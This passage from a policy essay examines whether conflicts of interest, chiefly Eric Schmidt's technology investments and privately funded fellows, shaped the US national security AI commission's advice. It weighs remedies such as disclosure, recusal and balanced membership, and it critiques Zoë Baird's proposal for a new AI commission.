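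But their evidence partly supports Whittaker. They reported that many universities had found commercial cloud services three to eight times as expensive as building their own systems. If the same were true for the government, the commission's preference for private technology could have cost taxpayers a lot as the service grew. This may be the best candidate for distortion in the final report, because the advice matched the interests of several members' employers and a cheaper alternative may have existed.

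The case is not proven. John Etchemendy, a director of the Stanford institute that campaigned for the service, told *Science* that a government facility would be obsolete within a few years, and he did not sit on the commission. Also, the initial request was for only $30 million a year. Whittaker predicted that nobody could run such a service independently of the big technology companies in the short or medium term. Two universities are now due to run its operations centre, which counts somewhat against her prediction, although companies may still supply much of the equipment.

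The disagreement is also partly about values. Whittaker wanted the country to pause the rapid development of AI while it built democratic oversight. Congress had asked the commission how to speed up that development, a goal that someone with no investments could also support.

### The case for private money

The government is short of people who understand AI, and it has to compete for them with universities and industry. Ho and his co-authors write that new PhDs in the field were once equally likely to go into universities or industry, but within a decade were twice as likely to choose industry. They also note that in 2016 the Pentagon was still using 8-inch floppy disks in a system that coordinated its nuclear forces.

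The pay gap makes this worse. In 2022, the usual ceiling on civil service salaries was less than a third of what Bajraktari earned at SCSP. Wei and colleagues, who worry about capture, recommend spending more on regulators' salaries and working conditions.

If philanthropists stopped paying for fellows, officials might have to rely more on technology companies, since ending the funding would not by itself supply neutral experts. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that policymakers who know they lack expertise look for it where it exists, and that the dominant technology companies supplying it have interests of their own. A foundation-funded fellow may have less of a conflict of interest than a company lobbyist, and has to answer to a federal supervisor. This is the best argument for the fellowships, and critics who simply want them abolished need an answer to it.

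Defenders can also argue that rival donors offset one another's influence. Open Philanthropy gave money to RAND, which proposed reporting rules for AI developers, while Schmidt's SCSP warned against rushing into national regulation. An official who listened to both would have heard two sides. *Hall of Mirrors* shows how this protection can fail if officials do not know who is paying whom. The protection also does little where both sides agree, as Schmidt's commission and several Open Philanthropy fellows did on restricting China's access to chip technology. Groups without a wealthy backer may not be heard at all.

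The remaining defence is that Schmidt believes what he says. In a statement to the Senate, he wrote that his work on the commission, his philanthropy and his time in business had all shaped his views. Someone convinced that AI will decide the balance of power between countries has good reason both to tell the government so and to invest in AI. On this account, critics who say his investments shaped his beliefs have the causation backwards. His foundation also had a Chinese investment that his advice was more likely to hurt than help, which is modest evidence that he was not simply advising for profit.

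Schmidt may well be sincere, but that would not settle whether his money distorted policy. A sincere belief can be wrong, and a rich person can promote it much more widely than an equally sincere person without money. People also easily believe things that benefit them, often without noticing.

### The same report without the holdings

If 15 people with no AI investments and no technology employer had published the same report, Warren's objection would no longer apply, because nobody on the panel could have profited. EPIC would still have complained that the report proposed no binding limits on government AI, and Whittaker would still have opposed renting computing power from the big companies. Their complaints about the advice have to be judged on its merits, whoever wrote it.

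Those 15 people would have had the same instructions from Congress, so they would almost certainly have called for more research money too. They might have chosen a different figure from $32 billion, but probably not a tiny one, since a Washington think tank was already asking for $25 billion a year.

They would probably have backed chip subsidies too, which had supporters in both parties before the final report. The research resource also had support outside the commission, since Ho and his co-authors say the Stanford institute led the call for it in 2020. Whittaker could object that university researchers depend on the same companies for money and computing power, so their support is not fully independent either.

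A panel without ties might have differed most from the commission on its preference for commercial technology. It might have asked for a cost comparison before ruling out a government data centre, or followed Stanford's plan to rent first and build later. It might also have been less keen for federal offices to look first for commercial products.

The absence of binding limits on AI probably had less to do with shareholdings. Mignon Clyburn, who did not work for a technology company, argued against writing such limits into law at the same meeting as Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Replacing Horvitz with an engineer who owned no shares might have changed nothing, but a civil liberties lawyer in either seat would at least have forced the commission to answer the case for a ban.

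All this is guesswork, because nobody can rerun the commission. But it suggests that the members' investments affected the report less than Congress's instructions did, and perhaps less than the panel's narrow range of views did.

### What each remedy would have changed

**Public disclosure.** If the government had published Schmidt's 38-page ethics form, readers could have compared his holdings with each recommendation and seen, for example, which chip companies he had stakes in when the commission voted. The report would probably have been much the same, because his colleagues already knew he was a technology investor.

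Disclosure would have made more difference at the science office. With a public list of staff and the source of each salary, people would have known in 2021 what they had to learn from leaked emails in 2022. Other officials could also have taken a colleague's funding into account. However, Bertrand and colleagues stress in their 2020 study that tighter control of visible spending may push donors towards less visible kinds. A rule that covered foundations but not companies such as Schmidt Futures would encourage that shift.

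**Recusal.** The existing law probably did not require Schmidt to stay out of broad strategy, and he could hardly have done his job as chairman if he had left the room whenever AI funding came up. But a narrower rule could have worked, under which Schmidt and the four company executives stepped aside when the commission decided how the research resource should obtain its computing power. Up to ten members would have remained. They might have recommended a public system instead, and if they had still preferred commercial technology, Whittaker's suspicion about their motives would have been much weaker.

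Without the executives as members, the commission would have lost some expertise, since they knew more than most people about running large computing systems. But they could have testified and left the decision to others.

Balancing the seats would probably have changed the text most. No one who chose the members was responsible for the balance of the whole panel, but Congress could have reserved two or three seats for specialists in civil liberties, the laws of war or the social effects of AI. A member such as Whittaker would have raised the objection to renting from big companies before the vote, when it could still affect the wording.

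She might also have refused to sign. Unanimity helped the commission win support for its proposals, and Congress might have been less receptive to a report with dissents, which would be a loss for anyone who thinks the advice was good. But a well-argued dissent would have helped lawmakers judge that advice.

**Pooled or public funding for fellows.** Pooling donations protects a fellow's independence only if no donor can earmark money for a particular person. The Day One Project already had many funders, yet an official described Schmidt Futures as the funding source for one named fellow. A ban on earmarking would have prevented this without ending the programme.

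AI Now and Data & Society criticized the research resource, but they wanted public research money to pay for fellowships that would place scholars of technology and society in federal agencies. So at least some of the critics support having fellows but object to who pays for them.

Ten fellows on the top ordinary civil service salary of 2022 would have cost about $1.8 million before benefits. That is a small sum for the government but more than a fifth of the science office's budget for fiscal 2023, so Congress would have had to provide extra money. Because private donors paid for only a handful of people at the office, public funding would have been a cheap way to avoid the dispute.

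**Limits on private successors.** Congress could have barred a commission's chairman from hiring its staff for a year after it closed. Schmidt could still have set up SCSP, but with a different team. By the time the commission closed, its report was finished and many of its proposals were law, so the ban would have had little effect on policy unless the staff had been holding back criticism in the hope of a job with him.

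Such a ban would also break up an experienced team. A less strict rule would let the staff move immediately but require the successor organization to publish its meetings with officials and its founder's relevant investments. SCSP would have lost very little by complying with that rule.

### Baird's proposal for a new commission

These choices may soon matter again. On 23 October, Zoë Baird called for Congress to create a bipartisan AI commission that would first report within six months (*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, 2026). Baird was a senior adviser to President Biden's Commerce Secretary and is now at the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank.

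She wants the members to include congressional leaders, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of the public interest and the private sector, AI developers among them. They would consider four subjects:

- what the federal government's role should be, and what abilities it has or needs
- what developers and users of AI should be responsible for, and how to enforce it
- how companies, agencies and allies should share information about risks
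- which international agreements are most urgent, including with China

In 2018, Congress told Schmidt's commission to find ways to advance AI for national security, while Baird's would start from the responsibilities of the companies that make it. If instructions matter as much as the thought experiment suggests, her commission would be more likely to recommend binding rules, even if some of the same companies took part. It would also have seats for public interest representatives, which the earlier panel most obviously lacked.

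Baird thinks the case for government action is already settled, partly because the leaders of AI companies are asking for it. "Industries do not typically lobby for their own regulation," she writes. That is too trusting. In the theory of regulatory capture that the economist George Stigler set out in 1971, established companies support strict rules because they keep new competitors out. The leaders may be sincere and right about the dangers, but a commission would still need to ask which companies a proposed licence or test would favour.

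Her article does not discuss conflicts of interest or mention Schmidt's commission. One of her models is a task force on national security that the Markle Foundation convened in 2002, when she was its chief executive. By her account, it gave the later 9/11 Commission a head start, and agencies began adopting its recommendations before that commission had finished. She presents the task force as a success, and it may have been one. But here too a private foundation paid for national security advice that the government then adopted, which is what critics of SCSP object to.

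The six-month deadline makes it more important to settle the rules in advance. EPIC took about eight months after suing to win the ruling that opened the earlier commission's meetings. On Baird's timetable, the new commission would publish its first report before a similar case ended. Congress would therefore have to write the requirements for open meetings, published ethics forms and recusal into the law creating the new commission, and name an official to enforce them from the first day.
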